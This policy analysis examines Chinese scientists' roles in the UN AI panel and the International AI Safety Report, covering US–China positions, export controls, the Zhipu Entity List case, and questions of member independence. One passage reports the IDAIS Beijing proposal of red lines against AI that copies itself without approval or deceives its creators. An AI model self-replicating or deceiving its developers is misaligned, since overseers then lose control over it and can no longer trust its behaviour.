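Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes the July report as the joint work of all 40 members. Neither Wang nor Song seems to have published an account of his part in it. Their terms run until 11 February 2029, so they can also work on the panel's first full annual report, planned for 2027.

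## Four views of Chinese participation

Few people seem to have written specifically about the Chinese members of either body. Most published arguments are about which institutions should deal with AI, or how far the United States and China can cooperate, but these arguments have clear implications for whether Chinese scientists should take part in the two assessments.

Bengio and the British government favour a shared assessment involving many countries, including China. The Chinese government wants the UN to lead and to focus on the needs of developing countries. The Trump administration rejects the UN panel. Some researchers put more hope in private meetings of scientists or in direct talks between the two governments.

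These views can overlap. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the Report's latest edition the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, is also a prominent advocate of direct talks.

### "A shared assessment needs China"

AI risks cross borders, and China builds some of the most capable models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophe anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. In May 2026, he expected Chinese models to soon match American models that had found security flaws experts had missed for decades. An assessment that ignored Chinese models and safeguards would therefore miss part of the danger.

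China also has knowledge that others could use. Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie researcher, describes China's system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models, backed by technical standards that experts from companies, universities and government write together. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) says that these rules did not dramatically slow innovation, and that future breakthroughs in testing could come from China. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the laboratory's results were similar to his company's.

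The other half of the argument is that governments are more likely to use an assessment if the main AI countries took part in it. In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN panel's design, three researchers linked to Oxford warned that excluding leading AI countries would "significantly undermine the Panel's credibility and legitimacy" (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). They were writing about governments' seats on a supervising council, but the same reasoning applies to scientists.

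Britain, which invited China to Bletchley, holds a similar view. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the British representative said that the panel's legitimacy and the wide use of its reports would depend on trust in its independence, scientific rigour and ability to reflect diverse perspectives (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026).

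Bengio told the Assembly in June that science is collaborative and that AI needs a global discussion because it is a global phenomenon. According to UN Transcripts, his co-chair, Ressa, said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, and that members from every region had found it easy to agree on most issues. Both have an interest in presenting the panel as a success. Ressa also admitted that consensus has a drawback, because 40 people who must agree move towards the centre, and she described the report as the floor of the panel's concern.

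One weakness in this case is that both bodies review existing research, and they don't need Chinese members to read Chinese papers. A writer in Montreal who reads Chinese could cover the Shanghai laboratory's tests. Nobody from that laboratory sits on either body. Chinese members add most when they know things that papers leave out, such as how regulators apply a rule in practice.

The argument that Chinese participation is useful is stronger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that including senior Chinese figures in international forums and publications helped establish AI safety as a possible policy priority in China. Its examples are the Bletchley summit and a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Both date from 2023, before either assessment existed, so they show that inclusion can influence Chinese policy but do not show that participation in these assessments has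 done so.

### "The UN should lead, and development should come first"

On 31 July 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, stated his government's position at a briefing for representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations. He called the UN "the main channel and the main platform for global governance on AI", according to the state-owned newspaper China Daily (2026). He presented WAICO, an intergovernmental AI organisation that China had just launched, as a complement to the UN's work.

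China's foreign ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023 and its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a short paper from MIRI, an American research institute that works on AI risk.

The case is mainly about fairness. AI will affect every country, but only a few can build advanced systems or decide who gets them. Fu said Xi wants a "just and equitable" system of global governance. In June, China's representative asked the UN panel to connect North with South, as well as science with policy.

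Capacity-building matters because a country without skills and computing power cannot use AI well or check what foreign companies sell it. Other governments have made this point more concretely than China has. Uganda told the General Assembly in June that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. At Fu's briefing, a Zambian diplomat, Moses Jeres, said that access to computing, rather than ambition or talent, was the main constraint for most African countries.

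If this argument is right, Wang and Song look like sensible choices for the panel. Their experience of cloud computing and industrial AI could well be more useful to developing countries than another expert's knowledge of catastrophic risk.

China's position also includes safety. Fu listed keeping AI secure and under human control among Xi's aims. Asked about regulation, he said that too much stifles innovation, but that letting companies do whatever they want could endanger societies.

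Many governments agree with much of this. Brazil told the June meeting that the UN was the most legitimate and inclusive place to discuss AI. Before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's priorities are therefore normal for a government but differ from those of most other groups the UN consulted.

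Britain supports a narrower version of the same goal. In June its representative backed capacity-building but emphasised access to scientific expertise, testing methods and shared tools "rather than infrastructure alone". A scientific panel can help directly with these, but it has no data centres to provide.

China's requests to the panel conflict, because it wants both scientific neutrality and "pragmatic recommendations" for developing countries. The panel can establish that many countries lack computing power, but whether richer countries should pay for it is a political choice. The European Union also tried to steer the panel at the same meeting, by suggesting nine topics for the panel's shorter briefs.

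### "AI is not the UN's business"

The United States stated its objection on 12 February 2026, when it forced a vote on the UN panel's membership and lost heavily. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle "technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

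Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, also said that the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that "authoritarian regimes" might influence (Newsday, 2026). She said such regimes wanted to impose their vision of "controlled surveillance societies", but did not name China in the published remarks. She criticised the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members and said the administration would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

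The United States has more to lose than any other country from a system in which every state has an equal voice. It has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the panel's figures. The panel cannot regulate anything, but it reports to a meeting of governments, some of which want more than information. In June, the Group of 77 and China asked the panel how it would approach technology transfer and how to address barriers arising from intellectual property. An American official could reasonably read those questions as a first step towards claims on American technology.

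But this complaint is weak when applied to the panel itself, since the panel only reports evidence and no single member can block its text. Guterres answered the point about selection by citing the independent review of the candidates. Lovelace's criticism still has some merit, because the UN has not said which members had a government's backing.

American policy has also been less absolute than the speech suggests. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, to speak at the Global Dialogue in July, where she emphasised adoption and economic growth. It has opened its own talks with China on AI risks too. The administration therefore seems to object more to the UN as a venue than to discussing these risks with China.

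The United States would rather work through a group of partners that it leads. In June, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Such a group can agree on trade and investment among its members, but it can tell them little about the safety of Chinese models, which supporters of a shared assessment would say is what the members most need to know.

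The argument about the UN's mandate also cannot explain American policy towards the Report, which listed no American nominee in 2026 even though it is not a UN project.

### "Other channels do more"

Sheehan, one of the doubters, argues that the two countries will each make their most important AI safety decisions at home, out of national self-interest. He does not expect binding agreements soon. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each side improves its own safeguards while sharing some testing methods and learning what the other is doing.

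Some protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, have to be global, but Singer thinks the United States and China must first "build the foundation for everyone else". Tanner and colleagues report, without naming individuals, that experts at a July 2026 meeting doubted the General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless Washington and Beijing were cooperating on specific problems.

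These people argue that scientific assessments cannot substitute for contact between those who build, test and regulate the most capable systems, though none of them argues that the assessments are useless.

#### The private dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a natural comparison because they involve some of the same scientists, including Bengio, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens them to the Cold War conference of scientists that contributed to several arms-control treaties and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

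The dialogues have some clear advantages. Mainland China supplies only about 4% of the Report's contributors, but it supplied about half of the 25 people IDAIS lists as signatories of its March 2024 Beijing statement. The Chinese signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

The participants can also recommend policies to governments, which the two assessments cannot do. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" that would ban the development of AI systems able to copy or improve themselves without human approval, deceive their creators or help build weapons of mass destruction. A statement from Shanghai in July 2025 called for compulsory safety evaluations and an international body to coordinate standards.

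The scientists took both statements directly to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS says that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". This is not much evidence of influence, because it is the organisers' account of polite interest at a meeting, and IDAIS points to no law or policy that followed.

The dialogues also represent a narrower range of opinion. People join because they already worry about extreme risks, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other scientists or governments believe. The Report must address comments from nominees of about 30 governments, and the UN panel includes members with very different interests, so agreement in either is harder to reach but more informative.

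The dialogues may not be rivals to the Report, since Bengio helped found them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the latest meeting, in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The initiative's director, Robert Trager, signed two of the earlier statements and co-wrote the Oxford paper on the UN panel's design.

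#### Direct talks between governments

Direct talks have produced at least one result. In 2024, after a year of diplomacy, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The UN panel could not have contributed much to this agreement, because its mandate excludes military matters.

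The first official talks on AI between the US and China went badly. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted an end to export controls. He thinks 2026 is a better time because China has since invested more in AI safety.

The two governments tried again this year. In September they agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Before a meeting in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according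 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

If the channel works, officials will exchange information that no public report could contain. But a day before the Shenzhen summit began, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No results from Shenzhen seem to be public yet.

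Direct talks also have American critics. In May, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner", and that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, were more open to talks. Sheehan argues that the talks don't require trust. A technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if nobody trusts its promises.

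The UN's supporters object that talks between two governments leave out everyone else. Morocco warned the General Assembly in June that without common action, "closed circles" would decide the rules for AI and exclude billions of people. Outsiders can also check published assessments, whereas governments can keep their talks secret or stop holding them.

### The Oxford proposal: give governments a vote

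Morse and colleagues accepted that independent experts should write the UN panel's report, but suggested giving governments some control over the final text. They thought governments would then take more notice of it.

Under their plan, the General Assembly would elect 40 states to a council for three-year terms. The council would approve the experts, whom the Secretary-General would propose, and then vote on their annual report:

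- The experts' draft would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted for a specific change.
- Any council member could add a footnote recording its dissent.
- The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus, but could do so with a two-thirds majority.

The paper modelled this partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board of 35 states approves updates to safety standards. It favoured a two-thirds vote over the unanimity that the IPCC needs, because AI changes too quickly for long negotiations. It argued that support from member states would bring a report more publicity and influence on policy.

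The experts would have faced stricter rules than the panel's members do now. Morse and colleagues wanted to exclude anyone with current direct ties, or significant indirect ties, to government or industry. Wang and Song would probably have failed that test, since they run institutes that local governments helped to set up, as would members who work for American technology companies. China's government could have argued for its interests openly on the council, instead of leaving outsiders to wonder whether its scientists were doing so.

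The voting rule has a serious drawback. Two-thirds of a 40-seat council is 27 votes. The Group of 77 and China has 134 members, about 69% of the UN's membership, so it would hold about 28 seats on a council with the same balance. If it voted together, it could rewrite any finding without any rich country's support. It probably wouldn't vote together on most scientific questions, but it might on technology transfer. The plan would therefore have made the American objection much stronger.

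Adopting the proposal would also have weakened the panel's claim to independence, which the European Union, France and Switzerland all describe as essential to its legitimacy or credibility. Nobody can say whether China would have paid more attention to a report it had helped approve, but the proposal does identify a real gap, since the present design gives governments no particular reason to support the findings.

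### What the disagreement depends on

Some of these differences are about values, such as whether development or safety should come first, and no evidence will settle them. Three others are about facts:

1. **How far did US–China tensions and export controls limit the Chinese role?** Bengio and Ressa suggest that scientists can work together despite political rivalry. If the rivalry kept important Chinese researchers or companies away, the assessments are less complete than their supporters hope.
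2. **Were the Chinese members independent, and did they change the reports?** Lovelace's warning about authoritarian influence would need evidence that a government had steered its scientists or the text. The argument that Chinese scientists make an assessment more complete would need evidence that they had added something.
3. **Did their presence make either assessment more credible to the Chinese government?** If Chinese officials rely on the findings more because Chinese scientists took part, even a small number of seats could be worth a lot. If they don't, the case for putting more effort into direct talks is stronger.

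## How US–China tensions and export controls limited the Chinese role

American export controls did not stop Chinese scientists from reading, commenting on or helping to write drafts of either assessment. The controls restrict advanced chips and some unpublished technology, and are much stricter for organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List.

Political tensions may have discouraged some people who were legally free to take part. A company founder might avoid foreign travel, for example, or a scientist at a state institute might keep quiet about unpublished results. But no public evidence shows that such pressures kept any particular Chinese scientist or company out. The US government was the only one that dropped off the Report's advisory panel between January 2025 and February 2026.

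The table shows whether each limit existed separately from whether it affected Chinese participation. "Documented" means public evidence establishes the point. "Plausible" means there is a clear way it could have happened but no direct evidence that it did. "Unsupported" means the known facts give no reason to believe it, or point the other way.

| Possible limit | Does it exist? | Did it reduce the Chinese role? |
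|---|---|---|
| Export rules against reading or commenting on drafts | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Export rules on unpublished technology | Documented | Plausible |
| Zhipu's place on the Entity List | Documented | Plausible |
| Chip controls | Documented | Plausible, through less safety research |
| China's place outside the testing network | Documented | Plausible |
| Chinese advice against travel to the United States | Documented, by press reports | Plausible for companies, weak for academics |
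| US visa and research-funding rules | Documented | Plausible but probably small |
| Chinese data and secrecy laws | Documented | Plausible |
| US withdrawal from the Report | Documented | Unsupported |

### What American export law covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American export controls on civilian goods, software and technology. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. A British official who sends American software from London to Beijing may therefore need an American licence.

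Under US export controls, people can export technology without shipping anything. They can "release" it by letting a foreigner inspect it, or by describing it in a conversation or an email. If an American engineer shows controlled source code to a Chinese citizen visiting California, the law generally treats that as an export to China. A conversation between scientists can therefore, in principle, need a licence.

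Four questions usually decide whether it does:

1. **Is the information "technology"?** In export law, this means information that someone needs to develop, produce, use or maintain a particular item. The rules don't cover other information.
2. **Is it published?** Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, from the US government's online copy of its regulations, information is outside the controls once anyone can get it without restriction. The exemption also covers a manuscript that its author hopes to publish and sends to a journal's foreign reviewers, or to researchers doing fundamental research.
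3. **Does it come from fundamental research?** This is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish, and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions.
4. **If the rules do apply, does this transfer need a licence?** Many don't. The answer depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

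The third exemption covers research intended for publication, even if no journal ever accepts it, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. It also applies to work with organisations on the Entity List, as BIS advises that a collaboration limited to fundamental research "cannot be subject to the Entity List's licensing requirements and policies".

But it does not cover everything researchers might use in their work. An American laboratory cannot give a listed institute a controlled tool just because the two plan to publish their results.

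Another exemption covers technology that people share while developing a standard they intend to publish. It could help with work like Song's on humanoid robots, but it is mainly for lightly controlled technology. The Report and the UN panel can't rely on the exemption because a scientific assessment is not a technical standard.

They rarely need to, because a summary of what AI systems can do seldom tells anyone how to build one.

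The exemption for manuscripts is slightly ambiguous about draft reports. It lists reviewers of journals, magazines, newspapers and trade publications, but not reviewers of a government-backed report. Academic reviewers such as Yao and Zhang could probably rely on the part about researchers instead, though a company might have a weaker claim to that status. This would matter only if the draft contained unpublished American technology, which is unlikely.

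### The Zhipu case

The United States put Zhipu, the Beijing developer that reviewed the January 2025 edition of the Report, on the Entity List on 16 January 2025, along with nine related companies. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the companies were listed because they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The one-sentence explanation doesn't describe any military project or mention the Report.

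A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Sellers now need a licence to supply Zhipu with anything the export rules cover, and officials start from a presumption of refusal.

In a statement dated 15 January (reproduced in Geopolitechs, 2025), Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business. It also promised to "continue to participate in the global AI arena" and to follow the highest safety standards.

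The listing came too late to affect Zhipu's review. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024, six weeks earlier, according to the UK government. The Report came out on 29 January, 13 days after the listing, and still credited Zhipu as a reviewer. Bengio's opening note discusses R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January, so someone was still editing the document after the listing, and the secretariat seems to have had time to remove Zhipu's name. Keeping it suggests that the secretariat saw no legal problem with the credit, or at least that nobody thought the listing important enough to act on.

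#### What would need a licence

Suppose Zhipu had reviewed another draft after it was added to the Entity List. The table compares its position with that of a Chinese university that is not on the list.

| Act | Zhipu | Unlisted Chinese university |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a draft that summarises published research | No licence | No licence |
| Sending comments to the secretariat | No licence | No licence |
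| Receiving unpublished test results that researchers intend to publish | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Receiving confidential test results that contain American technology | Licence needed, refusal likely | Depends on the technology |
| Receiving American AI chips | Licence needed, refusal likely | Licence needed for advanced chips |

Zhipu could read a statement in the draft that AI models have become better at finding security flaws, because such a statement is not "technology" under export control law. It could also read a summary of published experiments, which is not subject to the controls.

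The Entity List restricts what others may export, reexport or transfer to Zhipu, but it doesn't stop Zhipu from commenting on the report. Under American law, the company could tell the secretariat how it tests its own models. An American writer could also answer its comments, as long as the reply didn't contain controlled technology.

Receiving unpublished test results is the hardest case. A score, such as the share of virology questions a model gets right, probably isn't technology, because it doesn't help anyone build or operate the model. The software used to run the test might be technology, and so might details of how the company trained the model.

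Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, research results are outside the export rules while researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. If a company decides to keep the results confidential, the rules apply to any technology they contain. Zhipu could not receive ordinary American technology without a licence, though an unlisted university might still be able to.

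The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff help run the Report's secretariat, could need an American licence to send an American AI company's confidential technology to Zhipu in Beijing for its opinion. British export law might apply too. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to rely on public evidence, as the Report mostly does.

Zhipu would need a licence to receive any American chip, even an ordinary one, but reviewing a report does not require receiving chips.

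#### Did the listing cause Zhipu's absence in 2026?

Zhipu is not among the companies that reviewed the February 2026 edition. The listing is a plausible reason, but the evidence is weak.

The best argument for it is that companies and governments often avoid listed organisations even when the law allows contact. Checking each exchange with a lawyer is tiresome, and a British official might not want to explain to Washington why a company accused of helping China's military was reviewing a government-backed document. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), published the day after the listing took effect, predicted this kind of damage, but it was a forecast about the company's business and partnerships, not evidence about the Report.

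Several facts suggest that the export-control listing was not why Zhipu disappeared from the list of reviewers. Reviewing a normal draft needed no licence, the secretariat had credited Zhipu after the listing, and Zhipu said it wanted to remain active internationally. Shutterstock and Lelapa AI also disappeared from the list of reviewers, and neither has any obvious connection with US–China tensions. The 2026 edition includes no mainland Chinese company, which Zhipu's listing cannot explain.

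Zhipu may have refused, the secretariat may not have asked it, or the two may have failed to arrange a review in time. The secretariat could settle the question by publishing whom it invited and who declined.

### Are the Chinese members' institutions on the list?

Zhejiang Lab, which Wang directs, does not seem to be on the Entity List in the eCFR. The list does include Zhangjiang Laboratory in Shanghai, also known as "ZJLab", which is a different organisation.

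Zeng's position is less clear because the United States has listed parts of the Chinese Academy of Sciences individually. It listed the Shenyang Institute of Automation in June 2022 (George Mason University, 2022), the Institute of Physics in May 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), and the National Time Service Center in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Zeng works at the Institute of Automation in Beijing, which is separate, and these listings don't show whether it is listed too. The status of Song's Shanghai institute is also unconfirmed.

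A listing would not bar any of the three from either assessment. They could still read drafts, discuss published research and vote on the text. But a listing would make it harder for their institutes to get American equipment and confidential technology, and might make some foreign colleagues nervous about working with them.

The restrictions currently apply only to organisations named on the list, but the United States may soon extend them to many more. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, a rule from September 2025, would automatically extend them to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. The United States suspended the rule that November and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

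The rule would affect a listed institute's subsidiaries but not its parent organisation, so the whole Chinese Academy of Sciences would not become listed just because some of its institutes are.

### Chip shortages and safety research

Chips matter more for producing the evidence used in the assessments than for reviewing it. A Chinese adviser can comment on a draft without a data centre, but if Chinese laboratories can't get enough computing power, they may do fewer safety experiments and publish less research that the assessments could cite.

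Testing a finished model usually takes much less computing power than training it, but some safety research still needs a lot. Researchers may need to run an AI agent through thousands of long tasks, train several versions of a model to see which safeguards work, or repeat an experiment on models of different sizes. A company short of chips might reasonably use them first for products that earn money.

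China has much less computing power than the United States, but shortages haven't prevented serious Chinese work on testing, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks.

Chinese developers also release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers in other countries can test these models without help from China, so the assessments don't depend entirely on Chinese laboratories for evidence about them. The assessments still depend on the companies for information about how they trained their models and which safeguards they use in their own services.

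In January 2026, the US Commerce Department relaxed its policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began considering applications case by case. In November, it tightened the rules on remote access, which lets Chinese companies use advanced chips in other countries without importing them. BIS (2026) described the tighter rules as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing limits.

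The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing from the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule requires a licence for advanced computing equipment in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, including Hong Kong. It also extends licence requirements to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

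The November rule cannot have affected the UN panel's July report or any edition of the Report so far, but it could affect research that the next editions use. A large Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia may lose access to them, while a university that rents a few chips for a small experiment may fall below the rule's threshold.

### Political and legal pressures outside export law

#### The testing network

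In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which government bodies compare ways of testing AI. The members included the United States, the UK, Japan and Singapore, but not China, which had also not been part of the Bletchley testing agreement. Chinese institutions set up their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025.

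Government testers can discuss methods and problems before anyone publishes them, so staff at the UK AI Security Institute have access to conversations that Chinese advisers do not. This could put the Chinese advisers at a disadvantage when a draft discusses how much to trust a test, even though everyone receives the same text.

An effect on the Report is plausible but shouldn't be exaggerated, since most countries on its advisory panel are also outside the network. The panel includes Brazil, India and Nigeria, whose nominees have the same formal right to comment as those from Britain or Japan.

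#### Travel

In early 2025, American newspapers reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. The reports described guidance for these people, not a general ban on scientific travel.

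This is a poor explanation for why so few Chinese academics took part in the assessments. Reviewers can comment on a draft from home, and the UN panel's first in-person meeting was in Madrid. Tsinghua experts also signed the declaration from the IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026, so Beijing was probably not keeping all its senior scientists away from foreign discussions of AI risk.

Travel worries explain at most a small part of the Report's lack of Chinese companies, because a company can review the Report without sending an executive abroad. They could still have mattered more for companies than for academics, since an executive with confidential knowledge of a leading model is a more obvious security concern than a professor who writes about published research.

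#### US visas and research funding

American visa rules make some scientific contacts harder. A 2020 presidential order bars entry to certain Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military development. In May 2025, the State Department announced plans to revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields".

Neither assessment requires Chinese members to live or study in the United States. The UN panel's members might need to visit New York. The UN headquarters agreement obliges the United States to allow travel by experts on UN missions, but the US government has sometimes refused visas for UN business anyway.

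Research-funding policy has become more restrictive too. In December 2024, the US and China renewed their science and technology agreement but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. This doesn't directly affect the Report, which Britain runs, or the UN panel.

Visa and funding rules probably have a gradual effect that is hard to see. If fewer Chinese and American scientists study or do research together, fewer will know and trust each other when someone like Bengio, who already knew Yao and Zhang, looks for advisers. But there is no evidence that these rules kept any particular person from being chosen.

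#### Chinese data and secrecy laws

China's own laws may limit its scientists more than American export law does. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts sending "important data" abroad. A revised law on state secrets, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed. Both categories have unclear boundaries, so cautious people have reason to say less than the law allows.

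Zeng, Wang and Song all work for institutes that depend on the Chinese state or have its support. They could discuss a published paper with little risk, but they might hesitate to describe an unpublished test, a failure in a model the government uses, or how regulators privately treat a company.

Chinese members could add most by sharing such information. American rules can restrict the confidential technology that Chinese scientists receive, and Chinese rules can restrict the confidential information they share. This is probably the most serious limit on what the Chinese members can contribute. That is an inference, since no member has publicly described withholding anything for legal reasons.

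### The American nominees and the American withdrawal

While Zeng represented China on the Report's advisory panel, the US nominee for the January 2025 edition was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department, an expert on restricting China's access to technology. According to IFP, an American think tank where he now works, Khan had been the commerce secretary's main adviser on AI policy. He had also worked on chips and AI at the White House and advised the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

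Khan had earlier studied China's chip industry at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET lists his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and his research on China's imports of American, Japanese and Dutch chipmaking equipment. While at CSET, he supported export controls but wanted officials to target them carefully, "minimizing collateral effects".

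By July 2025, the US nominee was Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer for AI and technology, according to the UK government. Commerce was a natural choice because it also housed the American AI safety institute. But it also runs export controls and chairs the committee that listed Zhipu, so the same department was helping to review the Report while restricting one of the Report's reviewers.

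No public evidence connects Khan with the decision on Zhipu, or suggests that he or Warren tried to reduce Chinese involvement in the Report. Neither could have done so alone, because Bengio made the final decisions.

The United States then withdrew its support. In February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier versions of the second full edition but declined to sign the final one.

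The reason for the decision isn't known, and there is no evidence that it was China's presence. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The Trump administration might have disliked something in the text or might have wanted less to do with international bodies. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, and it voted against the UN panel's membership days after the Report came out.

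The withdrawal did not reduce China's role, as China kept its seat and Yao, Zhang and Ng all contributed again. American involvement also continued, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewing the draft, according to Bengio and colleagues.

### Talks and export controls in late 2026

Export controls have done more visible damage to official talks than to the scientific assessments. According to Singer, the 2024 talks in Geneva went badly partly because the Chinese side wanted the controls to end.

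The two governments are now trying to manage both subjects. They agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI, and their economic officials met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026), links that meeting to China's decision to extend its suspension of restrictions on 11 American organisations for two months from 10 November. The United States extended its own suspension of the ownership rule until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

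These short pauses have not settled the dispute. The United States introduced its remote-access rule days after extending the suspension, and in the same month as the leaders' summit in Shenzhen.

If the two suspensions end in January, more Chinese companies will need licences for American technology, and relations may worsen before the next editions of the assessments. Chinese scientists could still review ordinary drafts without an American licence. It is much harder to predict whether companies would agree to take part and how openly scientists would speak.

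## Whether the Chinese members were independent and what they changed in the reports

There is no public evidence that the Chinese government told any member what to write, or that a Chinese member changed a particular passage of either assessment. But almost all the drafting and reviewing happened in private, so either could have happened without leaving public evidence.

The published texts give some clues about the Chinese members' independence and influence. They contain passages that Beijing would welcome and others that it would not. The biggest changes in how they cover China follow changes in the market for AI models. The Chinese members had reasons to be careful about what they said, but so did many of the officials and company employees who worked with them.

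### Formal status and actual ties

UN panel members serve "in their personal capacities and not as representatives of any Government", according to the United Nations preliminary report, so Wang and Song would break that commitment if they took instructions from a government. Bengio and colleagues describe the members of the Report's Expert Advisory Panel as "representatives nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations". Zeng holds China's seat on that panel, and no published rule bars him from passing on his government's comments.

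That promise covers only instructions, so a member could still guess what officials would like to hear. Zeng works for a state academy, sits on two national committees and runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which could hardly operate without official approval. The Zhejiang provincial government helped found Wang's laboratory, and the Shanghai city government supported Song's institute.

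Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang work at a state university, but Bengio chose them and could stop inviting them if he thought they were speaking for Beijing. Ng, who works for a social enterprise, seems to have the weakest ties to the state.

State employment alone is a poor test of independence, since many good scientists work for governments. Qinghua Lu, an Australian member of the UN panel, works for her country's national science agency. But Communist Party committees help run Chinese universities and research institutes, and a Chinese scientist who openly contradicts national policy risks much more than an Australian one.

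The table applies the same test to members from several countries. It shows which members' jobs could create a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show whether any conflict influenced the text.

| Member | Seat | Main tie | Subjects it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng | The Report, government nominee | Chinese Academy of Sciences, national advisory committees | Chinese policy, surveillance |
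| Jian Wang | UN panel, personal capacity | Zhejiang Lab, past career at Alibaba | Cloud computing, open-weight models |
| Haitao Song | UN panel, personal capacity | Institute with city government support | Industrial policy, technical standards |
| Saif Khan | The Report, government nominee until 2025 | US Commerce Department | Chips, export controls |
| Hiroaki Kitano | The Report, government nominee in 2024 | Sony | Rules for companies |
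| Maximilian Nickel | UN panel, personal capacity | Meta | Open-weight models, rules for companies |
| Andrei Neznamov | UN panel, personal capacity | Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank | Russian products and policy |

#### Officials and company employees

Zeng was formally further from his government than many of the other nominees. At least 12 of the 30 national nominees listed in Bengio's interim report held government jobs, including the American and British nominees. This count, based on the employer or post printed beside each name, includes ministries, government departments, state authorities and chief scientific advisers, but not public research institutes or bodies that fund research or innovation.

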